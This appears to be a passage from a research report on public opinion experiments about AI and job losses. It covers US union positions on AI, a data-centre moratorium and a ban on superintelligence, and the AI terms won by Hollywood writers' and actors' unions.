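Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced speeches, but not for the pessimistic one, which is the closest to what a jobs campaign would say. The pessimistic speech left people about as willing to sign as before. A politician who warns about job losses may therefore run little risk of reducing mobilisation, but this experiment gives her no reason to expect an increase.

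The pessimistic speech may have had so little effect because many people already agreed with it. Before reading anything, 37 per cent of respondents described the effects of automation and AI on work pessimistically, and only 11 per cent described them optimistically. The speech raised concern about job losses mostly among the optimists.

Some groups did respond. The pessimistic speech increased willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points among people over 65, 5.2 points among people not in work, education or training, and 2.9 points among people whose occupations were highly exposed to AI. The researchers looked at a dozen groups, so one or two of these results may be due to chance, and the first two groups overlap because most people over 65 have retired. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues also found that the over-65s responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children.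 Many of these people have no job to lose, but they may be thinking of their grandchildren or the country. They also vote in large numbers.

### Saying and doing

About 43 per cent of survey respondents said they would sign a petition. At the end they received a link to the one they had chosen, and 320 people signed. That is just under 3 per cent of the sample, or roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would sign.

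The survey's design probably widened the gap. The polling company wouldn't allow the link next to the question, so people who intended to sign had to remember to do so at the end. Signing the public petition also meant giving up the survey's anonymity. Even so, these people had just spent a quarter of an hour thinking about AI and needed only to follow a link. Joining a union or changing one's vote takes much more commitment. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the whole US population would mean 6.8 million signatures, but a real campaign would first have to get everyone's attention.

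The people who signed a petition were also more moderate than those who only said they would. In the group that read no speech, 17 per cent said they would sign the pessimistic petition and 16 per cent the balanced one. Among people from all groups who did sign, 52 per cent chose the balanced petition and 36 per cent the pessimistic one. The balanced petition called on politicians to promote AI while protecting workers, which is almost the opposite of slowing it down. The pessimistic petition called for protection and a "fair and just transition", so even its signatories were asking for help in adjusting to AI. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to speeches, so they don't know whether the pessimistic speech changed what anyone did on the website.

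The researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later. About half said they had become politically active on the subject or would do so, mostly by discussing it with family, friends and colleagues. By then the speeches no longer had any detectable effect on their policy views. One speech is a weak treatment, and hearing the same message for months might have a more lasting effect. But this experiment shows that people's intentions can be far from what they do, and Trippenbach and colleagues measured only intentions on the day and what respondents said might move them to act.

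### Forecasts and factory robots

In March 2024, Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether people would demand limits after hearing that AI could take their jobs soon. Of the four groups in their study of 2,440 American adults, three read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth received no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing work to technology but barely changed their policy views, including support for retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

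Only the most distant date, 2060, raised worry by a statistically significant amount. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found that date more believable. If so, the result reflects distrust of bold predictions more than indifference to losing a job, and people might respond differently once they have seen AI do more. Still, saying that the danger was close did not make campaigners' warnings more persuasive in early 2024.

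In an earlier experiment, Ladreit gave participants a story about a food company cutting a fifth of its workforce, rather than a forecast. She asked them to choose between the statement that firms are justified in replacing people with robots if they get better work at lower cost and the statement that there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace. When the story gave no reason for the layoffs, 35.7 per cent chose the first statement. The share was 4.2 points higher when the layoffs were attributed to automation, which fits her finding that people did not see automation as especially unfair.

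This is bad news for advocates of restriction, who need people to feel wronged, though most of Ladreit's participants still preferred limits after reading about the machines. The story also made readers more pessimistic about technology's effect on American workers in general, but not on their own careers. They may have seen factory robots as a threat only to other people's jobs, and a story about AI replacing office staff could be harder for many readers to dismiss.

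Messages about other economic shocks seem to have more effect than messages about automation. Ladreit cites an experiment by Di Tella and Rodrik in which reading about trade shocks produced strong demand for protection, while reading about automation had relatively small effects. Battiston and colleagues cite similar research by Borwein and others, in which promising to protect workers helped political candidates less when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring, the movement of jobs abroad. Choosing a candidate is closer to voting in an election than answering a policy question is, though nobody in these studies cast a real vote.

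### Seeing AI do the work

People might react more strongly to a demonstration than to a speech. For *What If You See It?*, an unpublished manuscript from 2025, Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers videos of a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. According to a one-sentence summary by Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for classic redistribution. The summary gives no figures or direction, but support for restriction presumably rose.

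If so, this is some of the most useful evidence that people want restriction instead of compensation. A worker whose main task is done by a machine may want to keep her job, and a larger welfare cheque would not give it back. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a similar result from another experiment, in which Gallego, Kuo, Manzano and Fernández-Albertos found that information about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. However, Haslberger and colleagues use "slowing change" to mean slowing the adoption of new technologies, which is a limit on use.

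Haslberger and colleagues' own experiment produced nearly the reverse. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 British adults who already had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two persuasive texts and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Those who used it were no more afraid of losing their jobs, and they were less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity or to support government limits on its use. But they became more supportive of social policy and placed themselves further to the left.

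Haslberger and colleagues think participants expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about other people. That would explain why they wanted a stronger safety net and fewer limits on AI, a bad combination for anyone hoping to slow it. The sample may have made this result more likely, because the participants had opened ChatGPT accounts by July 2023 and so were early adopters.

The two demonstrations also put people in different positions. Haslberger and colleagues' participants were in charge of a tool that helped them finish a tedious test. The workers in the video study watched a machine do the central part of their job without them. If that difference explains the results, attitudes may depend on how employers introduce AI, though neither experiment tested this directly. A lawyer who uses AI to draft letters faster may come to like it, while a colleague who trains it to take over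 her own cases may want it banned.

### Jobs against prices

The speeches and videos focus on work, but AI could also make goods and services cheaper. A conjoint experiment can measure how people weigh jobs against lower prices. Researchers describe imaginary situations with several features, set each feature at random, and ask people which situation they prefer. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one affects the choice.

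Suppose people choose between situations. In half of them, AI cuts employment by 5 per cent, and in the other half employment stays the same. Prices, which are varied separately, either fall by 10 per cent or stay the same. If people choose situations with steady employment 58 per cent of the time and those with job losses 42 per cent of the time, the effect of employment is 16 percentage points. Prices can't explain that gap, because they fall equally often in both groups. If people choose situations with falling prices 60 per cent of the time and those with steady prices 40 per cent of the time, the effect of prices is 20 points. In this invented example, people care slightly more about a 10 per cent price cut than about a 5 per cent loss of jobs.

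In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. They described changes in jobs and prices caused by generative AI or by offshoring. In every scenario, participants were at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs. Participants also preferred AI to offshoring, especially if they were Democrats.

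This suggests that AI companies could answer a campaign about layoffs by pointing to cheaper services, much as cheaper cloth reduced sympathy for the Luddites. But participants in a conjoint experiment are told how AI has affected prices. A real customer may never learn that AI made her insurance slightly cheaper, while a mass layoff is easy to report. Concern about prices could also turn people against AI if they think data centres are raising their electricity bills. A campaign about both jobs and household bills might do better than one about jobs alone, but its supporters would have even less reason to focus on frontier training.

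### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they showed people different things and asked them different questions.

| Study | What people saw or did | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Short messages in sets of four | Which seemed strongest | Jobs first, existential risk last |
| Menon and Zhang | A date for AI that replaces workers | Worry and policy views | Slightly more worry, little policy change |
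| Ladreit | A story about layoffs caused by machines | Policy views and fairness | No wider demand for intervention |
| Battiston and colleagues | A politician's warning | Demand for intervention | Up 6.7 points |
| Battiston and colleagues | The same warning | Willingness to sign a petition | No clear change |
| Anelli and others | AI doing their own main task | Policy views | A change on restriction, none on redistribution |
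| Haslberger and colleagues | Using ChatGPT for office tasks | Attitudes and policy views | Fewer limits, more social policy |

People who read a forecast with a date in it have to imagine a loss, and most of them seem not to imagine their own. In the speech, a politician names someone to blame and promises action, which may be why it raised demand for intervention when the forecast did not. People who watch AI do their own work have much less to imagine, and this is the only treatment in the table that may have increased support for restriction in particular. This pattern is consistent with anger growing as AI enters more workplaces. But it rests heavily on one unpublished study, and the researchers asked their questions in different years and countries.

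The choice of measure matters as much. Calling a message strong or agreeing that politicians should intervene requires no commitment. Promising to sign a petition requires a little, and the effect of the pessimistic speech disappeared on that measure. Unlike the studies of robots and imports, none of these experiments recorded real votes.

Most of the randomised evidence is also old for this subject. Ladreit ran her survey in 2022, and Battiston and colleagues ran theirs in late 2024, when the main parties in all three countries said little about AI. Only 24 per cent of their respondents who read no speech knew that language models work by prediction. Voters in late 2026 have heard much more about AI and layoffs, and speeches on either subject now come from real politicians who are proposing bills. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence that a jobs campaign would fail to mobilise people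 today. A newer trial might provide better evidence. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people videos about technology replacing or assisting workers, then measure their support for regulating AI. The registration was written before the fieldwork and contains no results.

None of the descriptions of these studies mentions a limit on frontier training as a separate option. Battiston and colleagues' nine policies include stronger regulation of AI and social media, but they defined it in terms of privacy, data collection, face recognition and the spread of information. Ladreit asked about limits on replacing workers, and Haslberger and colleagues asked about limits on using AI. Respondents therefore had no way to say that they wanted to stop companies from training more powerful models, or that they were happy for training to continue as long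 as their own jobs were safe.

Menon and Zhang came closest to measuring support for slowing AI, though they asked about increasing funding for AI research. Participants had just read that AI might replace software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The message did not noticeably change their views on the funding.

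## What unions and labour federations ask for

Polls and experiments rarely let people choose a limit on frontier training, but union delegates write their own demands and could ask for one. In 2026 American unions mainly asked for a say in how employers use AI and help for people who lose work to it. They split over whether to pause building data centres. The few labour organisations that backed a ban on the most advanced research did so by signing a statement that a wider coalition had written.

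### The AFL-CIO's principles

The AFL-CIO is the largest federation of unions in the United States, with 65 affiliated unions and nearly 15 million workers. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out eight principles, most of which concern the workplace. The federation wants employers to negotiate with unions before they adopt new technology. It wants a person to review automated decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal, and workers to be able to appeal them. If AI removes jobs, it wants workers to get advance notice, income support, retraining and help finding other work.

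Some of the principles would also affect the companies that build AI. Developers would need creators' consent to train models on their work, and would have to pay them. That could make training more expensive, but it would not limit the size of a model. The federation also wants unions to take part in government-funded AI research. This demand would not cover most frontier training, which customers and investors pay for. The federation wants AI companies to face heavy penalties when their systems harm workers or the public. Large enough penalties might persuade a company to delay a release, though a rich company could treat them as a running cost.

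When the federation launched these principles, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, called unregulated AI an "existential threat to workers, the public and humanity", according to the AFL-CIO. Gonzalez was supporting workplace rules, whereas safety campaigners use similar language to argue for a halt to research.

Delegates took a more combative tone at the federation's convention in Minneapolis in June 2026. The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026) says working people should decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI. "Whether" could cover frontier training, but the resolution then endorses the same eight principles and promises a campaign for state laws on harmful uses of AI, a stronger safety net and bargaining over AI at work. It passed easily, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

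Much of this campaign takes place in the states. The AFL-CIO's state federations formed an AI task force in summer 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* (2025) describes unions working with legislators across the country to restrict employers' use of AI. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts AFL-CIO and co-chairs the task force, told Axios that an executive order on AI from California's governor was "just more research, and what we need is action".

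Unions asked Congress for much the same. The signatories of the Economic Policy Institute's letter *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation* include the AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers of America, the Service Employees International Union and the UFCW. They wanted basic federal protections for workers that states could add to. They did not ask for a limit on training, although one signatory, Encode AI, endorses a ban on superintelligence. Safety advocates had hoped to bring labour into their own campaigns, but in this case at least one safety group backed labour's demands instead.

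### Teachers and public employees

At its convention that July, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has nearly 2 million members, adopted a resolution called *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In August, the convention of the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), which represents public-service workers, passed separate resolutions on AI at work and on data centres. The table sorts the main demands from all three conventions.

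| Union body | Job protection | Compensation | Data centres | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO, June | Bargaining over AI, and laws against harmful uses at work | A stronger safety net and more training | Union labour, with owners paying a fair share of energy and water costs | None |
| AFT, July | Bargaining over AI, and a right to refuse untested systems | A "tech tax" to fund retraining, pensions and public services | Enforceable limits on energy, water and carbon | None |
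| AFSCME, August | Bargaining over AI, and no AI decisions about people's rights | Retraining and support, with taxes on the AI industry to pay for them | No subsidies, and possible support for state and local moratoriums | None |

All three put bargaining first, partly because some employers refuse to bargain over AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), AFSCME complains that state and local governments treat the use of AI as a management right. The union wants the law to make AI a mandatory subject of bargaining, which would oblige employers to negotiate over it. It also accuses officials of using AI as an excuse to cut jobs and services when budgets are short. AFSCME is a long way from negotiating over what OpenAI trains, because it is still fighting for the right to bargain over the software its members' employers use.

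AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026) says the union and its affiliates "should consider supporting" state and local moratoriums to allow time to study the effects of construction. It cites water use, electricity bills, lost tax revenue, pollution, noise and the loss of open space, but does not mention jobs lost to AI. A separate AFSCME resolution on AI at work does discuss lost jobs, but asks for bargaining, retraining and taxes instead of a moratorium. Delegates approved both resolutions during the last two days of their convention, according to AFSCME's *30 convention resolutions passed on Aug. 20-21*.

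The teachers similarly listed their demand for limits on data centres' energy and water use under environmental harm, and their demands for bargaining and a right to refuse AI under job losses. Strict limits could slow the building of data centres and so slow training. But in both unions, the demands that might slow training came from concern about the environment and local costs, while fear for jobs led to demands on employers and on AI companies' profits.

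The same convention of public employees also called for a four-day, 32-hour week, which would share out the work if AI left less of it. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, spoke about sharing the gains when he appeared with Sanders in April, and Futurism quotes him as saying that the "working class has to get our fair share". As in the debate of the 1960s, people who want a share of the gains have less reason to want the technology stopped.

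### The split over data centres

The dispute most relevant to frontier training is over a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt data centre construction until Congress passed laws to make AI safe and share its benefits. Unlike a rule about layoffs, a long federal moratorium could slow frontier training.

National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, has endorsed the bill. The union's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says corporations want to profit from replacing nurses and other critical workers with AI. It also warns that automated nursing care would be less safe and that AI could pass patients' records to immigration authorities. Jamie Brown, the union's co-president, has said hospital executives use AI to justify unsafe staffing levels and override nurses' judgment.

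The nurses are therefore the best example of a union whose fear of replacement has led it to support something close to a training limit. But they also have several other reasons for supporting the bill, and even if it passed, hospitals could keep using AI that runs in existing data centres.

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has also endorsed the moratorium. Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* lists the Association of Flight Attendants among the unions behind the bill, but Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reported in June that the union had not formally endorsed it. The union's president, Sara Nelson, did say "we got to slow down", and she wanted rules in place first to stop employers from using AI to monitor or displace workers.

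Reports can overstate union support for a pause. In April about half a dozen union leaders, including the heads of the AFL-CIO, the Auto Workers and both big teachers' unions, stood beside Sanders as he called for the moratorium. Only the nurses' and flight attendants' leaders explicitly supported a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law, though Futurism described the group as renewing his call for a pause. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, said afterwards, "We did not call for the moratorium."

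### Why the construction unions object

Data centres are a source of work for electricians and pipefitters. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance with more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada, has partnered with OpenAI and Microsoft to build facilities and train workers. Data centres account for only 2.3 per cent of American construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law, but some trades get far more of the work than others. In a letter to a New Jersey congressman who had supported a national moratorium, McManus (2026), president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said its members work on more than 90 per cent of the country's data centres, which need huge amounts of piping.

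Construction workers need a new job each time they finish a building, whereas a nurse usually has one employer for years. Todd Vachon, who studies labour at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that union members in construction count on the union to connect them to jobs and live on unemployment benefits when there is no construction. A moratorium would therefore threaten these unions' ability to find work for their members.

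Construction unions have fought hard against a ban on data-centre construction. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) told its roughly 900,000 members in May to lobby Congress against any such ban. It also gave them a message to post on social media, Truthout reports. McManus reminded a New Jersey congressman that the union had more than 1,000 members in his district, and accused him of "pandering to extreme activists". Construction unions also attend council meetings to help companies win approval for unpopular projects. In Colorado, a labour coalition that includes the AFL-CIO and the construction workers' union LiUNA opposed a bill to regulate data centres, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*.

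Faiz Shakir, Sanders' chief political adviser, says a few years of good construction jobs are not worth it if AI then destroys many permanent ones. This is a reasonable argument about the working class as a whole, but union leaders answer to their own members. An electrician who builds data centres earns her wages now, while the jobs AI may later destroy belong mostly to people in other unions or in none. She may also expect to move from one data centre to the next for as long as the boom lasts.

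The construction unions accept some regulation. McManus wrote that everyone agrees on the need for "meaningful guardrails", and the IBEW wants strong labour standards on data-centre projects. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, also agreed in June that AI needs guardrails but said a moratorium was not "the way to get there", Truthout reports. Nurses and professors are among the moratorium's supporters, but Lynch said data centres would serve the hospitals and universities where they work.

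As a compromise, the federation demands that union members build, run and maintain data centres in the United States, and that the owners pay their fair share of taxes, energy and water. Every affiliate can accept this, but it depends on construction continuing. Shuler calls the choice between workers and communities false. That may be true of water bills, which better rules could reduce, but a pause has no effect unless it stops some construction.

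Nelson said the June resolution fell short, and wants all the unions to meet and discuss how AI affects their sectors. Vachon points out that the AFL-CIO eventually managed a similar conflict over climate change, but he thinks AI will be harder because the technology itself threatens members' jobs.

The construction unions also influence AFL-CIO unions whose members don't build data centres. Weingarten said the AFT was "deferring to the AFL-CIO" on the moratorium, although the AAUP, an AFT affiliate, had endorsed it. Objections from electricians and plumbers therefore help keep a teachers' union with nearly 2 million members out of the campaign. AFSCME moved closer to the nurses' position in August, but its resolution covers only state and local moratoriums. A company that cannot build in one county can look for land in another, so a local ban may do little to reduce the total amount of computing.

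### Money from AI companies

In 2025 the AFT announced that it would open a training centre in New York, the National Academy for AI Instruction, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Weingarten says the academy will put teachers in charge of how schools use AI. The venture capitalist Roy Bahat, who first proposed the academy, wrote that if it can work out how to train teachers to use AI, "maybe we can figure it out for other occupations".

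Some union members object to the money and to how their leaders accepted it. Lois Weiner, a writer and teachers' union activist, told Truthout that leaders made the decisions without informed debate among members. Trevor Griffey, a labour historian and officer of a local AFT union, thinks the national union has spent too much effort helping teachers adapt to AI and too little organising them to resist it.

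The funding does not appear to have stopped the AFT from criticising AI. Since the announcement, the union has called for a tax on AI profits, opposed AI for pupils in elementary schools and endorsed a ban on developing superintelligence. But the funding also gives the union a project that depends on schools adopting AI. In the July resolution, delegates asked for research on AI's effects "free from corporate influence or industry funding" and also promised to promote the academy as a "trusted, educator-led initiative".

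It is harder to tell whether the money affected the AFT's decision not to back the moratorium, because Weingarten's stated reason, solidarity with the AFL-CIO, is enough to explain it. The construction unions' links with AI companies also explain little about their position, since those unions would want the work even if the companies gave them nothing else.

Two of the leadership's critics want unions to fight harder, but mostly for job protection and compensation. They don't necessarily want a limit on AI training either. Griffey wants unions to resist harmful automation and push for full employment or a universal income. Vishal Reddy, who negotiates for nursing home workers, suggests testing demands such as a four-day week, a basic income and AI dividends to see which appeal to the most workers.

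### Unions that support a ban on superintelligence

The clearest union support for a limit on frontier research is in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its endorsers include the AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's technology arm, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. One of its 33 principles is that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Another would prohibit AI systems designed to improve themselves without human involvement. These principles would restrict which systems companies may build, regardless of how employers use them.

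The declaration also describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors and companions, and then in most jobs, which is a concern unions can easily share. This connects job loss with loss of control, since machines that do most of the work could also leave people with little power over how society is run. The declaration shows that labour organisations will sign on to a training limit when someone else proposes it as part of a broad appeal.

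It is less clear how much unions will do for the ban. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, describes how the coalition wrote the declaration over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Conservative Christian groups, progressive campaigners and AI safety organisations all signed. One version of the text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, asks signatories to agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so a union could sign without accepting every one. AFL-CIO and AFT delegates wrote their own resolutions a few months later, and neither group included the ban.

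Early coverage of the Sanders and Casar bill, which would make a similar ban law, did not mention unions either. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) lists current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters, but does not name all of them.

The declaration suggests that asking for a direct limit on training might divide labour less than asking for a moratorium on data centres. Within about three months, the AFL-CIO's technology arm endorsed a ban on superintelligence and the AFL-CIO's president rejected a pause on data centres. An electrician can support both positions. Most planned data centres could still go ahead without superintelligence, because companies also need them to run existing models.

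But this may be because the ban is still an abstract idea. If a government enforced one, AI companies might cancel some of their largest construction projects, and the people who expected to build them would object. Endorsing a ban now takes no work away from a union's members, so it is weak evidence of what the union would do if a ban were enforced.

### How many exposed workers belong to a union

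Even if union leaders agreed, they could speak for only a small part of the workforce. According to Bloomberg Law, about 11 per cent of American construction workers belonged to a union in 2025, compared with 5.9 per cent of other private-sector workers. The lower figure covers car plants and warehouses as well as banks and law firms, so it doesn't show exactly how many office workers exposed to AI are members, but it does show that most private-sector workers who lose their jobs to AI will have no union to complain to.

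Who belongs to unions affects what the labour movement asks for. The people with the most to gain from data centres already have large, well-organised unions, but many of those with the most to lose have no vote at a union convention. A junior analyst whose bank stops hiring, for example, has no say in the AFL-CIO's position on the moratorium. Unions do represent some exposed office staff, such as the clerks and caseworkers in AFSCME, but a city government's clerks have little influence over the companies that train frontier models.

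The AFL-CIO plans to grow by at least 2 million members by 2032, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. That would be an increase of about 13 per cent. If many of the new members were office workers afraid of AI, opinion inside the federation could shift towards restricting it. But organising a workplace takes time, and employers can replace workers with software more easily before a union contract is in place than after.

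Unions have one direct way to slow frontier training, because their members build its data centres. Pipefitters and electricians could delay new computing power by refusing to work on the largest sites, but their unions are lobbying to keep construction going.

### Action across borders

Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy needs labour movements in many countries to demand a research ban at about the same time. At its June convention, the AFL-CIO promised to promote worldwide AI standards that put workers first, North Shore AFL-CIO reports. Common standards could stop employers from moving work to wherever the rules on AI are weakest. However, they would govern how employers treat workers, so a country could adopt all of them while its companies trained ever larger models.

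The federation's other demands favour national competition. It wants companies to put data centres in the United States, partly for national security, and to make the equipment there too. Sean McGarvey, president of the building trades alliance, celebrated the start of work on a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle in Michigan, saying his members were helping America to lead "in the next era of innovation". But Shuler has called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". An international ban would need the support of both their organisations, and McGarvey's members could lose work to protect jobs in other trades and countries.

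## What writers, actors and other creative workers have won

In 2023 Hollywood's writers and actors were among the first large groups of workers to strike over generative AI. They were also striking over pay from streaming. Both unions won rules on when studios may use AI, whose permission they need and what they must pay. Neither agreement bans AI or stops AI companies from training models on films and scripts.

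### The writers' 2023 agreement

The Writers Guild of America negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the guild initially demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that it not serve as source material, and that nobody use members' scripts to train it. The studios rejected the limits on AI writing and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over, and Yes, Studios Can Use AI*. The guild credits the final contract to its 148-day strike in a comparison of the studios' offers before and after the strike (WGA, 2023).

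Studios pay much less for revising a script than for writing one. Writers feared that a studio would generate a rough draft with AI and then hire a person at the lower rate to fix it (*Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, 2023). The AI clauses in the writers' contract mostly deal with this problem (WGA, 2023).

- AI is not a writer, and the text it produces is not "literary material", the category on which writers' pay and credit depend.
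- A company that gives a writer AI-generated text must tell her so, and must pay and credit her as if she had started without it.
- A writer may use AI if the company agrees and she follows its policies. The company can refuse, but it cannot make her use a program such as ChatGPT to write.
- If the guild asks, each company must meet it at least twice a year to discuss how it uses AI.

Suppose a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires a writer to rewrite it. The studio must pay her at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra fee due to a writer who receives no material to work from. If it then hires a second writer to revise her version, he gets only the rewriting rate. The studio may still use AI, but that doesn't reduce the first writer's fee.

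The contract may protect more jobs through a rule that doesn't mention AI. A series with 13 or more episodes needs at least six writers in its writers' room, unless one person writes every episode, according to the WGA. A studio would have to hire all six even if AI let three of them do the work.

The guild did not win its demand on AI training. Both sides reserved their legal rights, so the guild can still argue that training AI on a writer's work infringes rights the writer has kept, and a studio can argue that it does not.

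### The actors' 2023 agreement

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days, from 14 July to 9 November 2023 (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). Its members feared that studios would copy their faces and voices. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use the scans for any purpose, including training AI. The studios disputed that account at the time.

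The agreement regulates "digital replicas", which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. A studio must describe how it plans to use a replica, get the actor's consent, and ask again before using it in another project, according to TheWrap's *What SAG-AFTRA’s Contract Gives — And Doesn’t Give — on AI Protection*. The studio owns the replica but usually has to pay the actor again to use it, as SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains.

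This right to consent protects some actors more than others. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) tells members that a producer may refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. A star can probably refuse and still get the part, but a background actor who needs the day's pay may feel she has to agree.

The union won less on synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that don't copy any real actor. A studio that wanted to use one had to notify the union and bargain with it. But the rule did not cover non-human characters, and the union could claim only money if a studio broke it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV Theatrical Contract*.

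Some members thought this was too weak. The actors Justine Bateman and Matthew Modine gave AI as a reason to vote against the deal, Fortune (2023) reported. The deal passed with 78 per cent of the vote. The union's leaders argued that they needed some language in the contract that they could build on later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023).

### Video games and advertisements

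SAG-AFTRA's video-game performers struck from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI. Their strike lasted almost three times as long as the film and television actors' strike. The contract they approved in July 2025 requires companies to get consent for digital replicas and disclose how they will use them. During a strike, performers can suspend their consent to the use of their replicas to create new material. They also won an immediate pay rise of about 15 per cent. Games take years to make and performers do only part of the work, so a strike hurts a game company more slowly than a film studio. That may be why this one lasted so long.

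The union's 2025 contracts for advertisements went further, with its first restrictions on training generative AI with performers' work, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Board Approves Commercials Contracts*. Advertisers need a performer's consent to train AI on her data. SAG-AFTRA adds that they must also pay one and a half times the usual session fee when they use a replica to generate a performance. These rules protect the people who appear in the advertisements, but a developer can train an equally powerful model without their work.

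### The 2026 film and television negotiations

In 2026 both unions reached agreements without a strike. Fortune (2026) reported that the writers settled within weeks, and 90 per cent of those who voted approved the deal. Their main aim was to rescue their health fund, which the WGA says should gain at least $321 million over four years.

The writers' one new AI term requires studios to notify the guild about training licences, but the text published by the WGA covers only licences that an outside company pays for. A studio doesn't have to tell the guild if it trains its own model or gives scripts to a sister company. Amazon, for example, owns a film studio and trains AI models. The guild can ask to discuss payment for a licence, but it cannot block the licence or insist on a share. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* concludes that licensing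 scripts for training will be only slightly more trouble for studios.

The actors won more, as Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out.

| Issue | 2023 terms | 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Also a test of added value, a strict timetable and potentially larger damages |
| Existing replicas that the studio did not make | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | At least the day rate, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them |
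| Using a replica to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Licensing performances to train AI | No notice required | Notice of paid licences to outside companies, and a meeting if the union asks |

Before the talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A studio that used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what it would otherwise have paid a human. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios refused because they were not yet using synthetic performers (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*).

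The actors' union contract requires a studio that wants to put a synthetic performer in a human role to show that the performer adds "significant additional value" to the production, even compared with a replica of a real actor, whom the studio would have to pay. The contract doesn't define the phrase, so arbitrators may have to. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that he expects the whole process to take about a month and the uncertainty to deter studios. It could deter a production that has already booked its sound stages. However, a character with a human voice doesn't count as synthetic, so a studio could avoid the test by generating the face and hiring someone to speak the lines.

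The actors also won a limit on the use of their replicas during a strike. If a studio needs an actor's consent to use her replica, and she could refuse to work, it can't use the replica until the strike ends. Without such rules, a studio could finish a film using replicas of striking actors.

As jobs became scarcer, the guild's writers concentrated on keeping their health insurance rather than fighting harder over AI. Michele Mulroney, president of the guild's western branch, spoke of "industry contraction" when members approved their contract, according to WGA (2026). The guild also wrote in its summary that fewer jobs had strained the health fund. Sterri and Skjelbred expect job losses to make workers more militant. The writers' response doesn't fit that prediction, but it is a weak test because the decline had causes other than AI and the 2023 contract already protected writers from some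 of AI's effects.

### Copyright campaigns

Creative workers also use copyright law to try to control AI training, mostly by asking for disclosure, consent and payment. SAG-AFTRA sponsored AB 412, a California bill to make developers disclose more about the copyrighted material they use to train generative AI (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). In October 2026 the writers and actors backed The New York Times in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI (WGA).

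If the newspaper wins, developers could still buy licences or use other material. A guild whose members received a share of each licence fee might want studios to sell more licences.

### The actors' union and SB 1047

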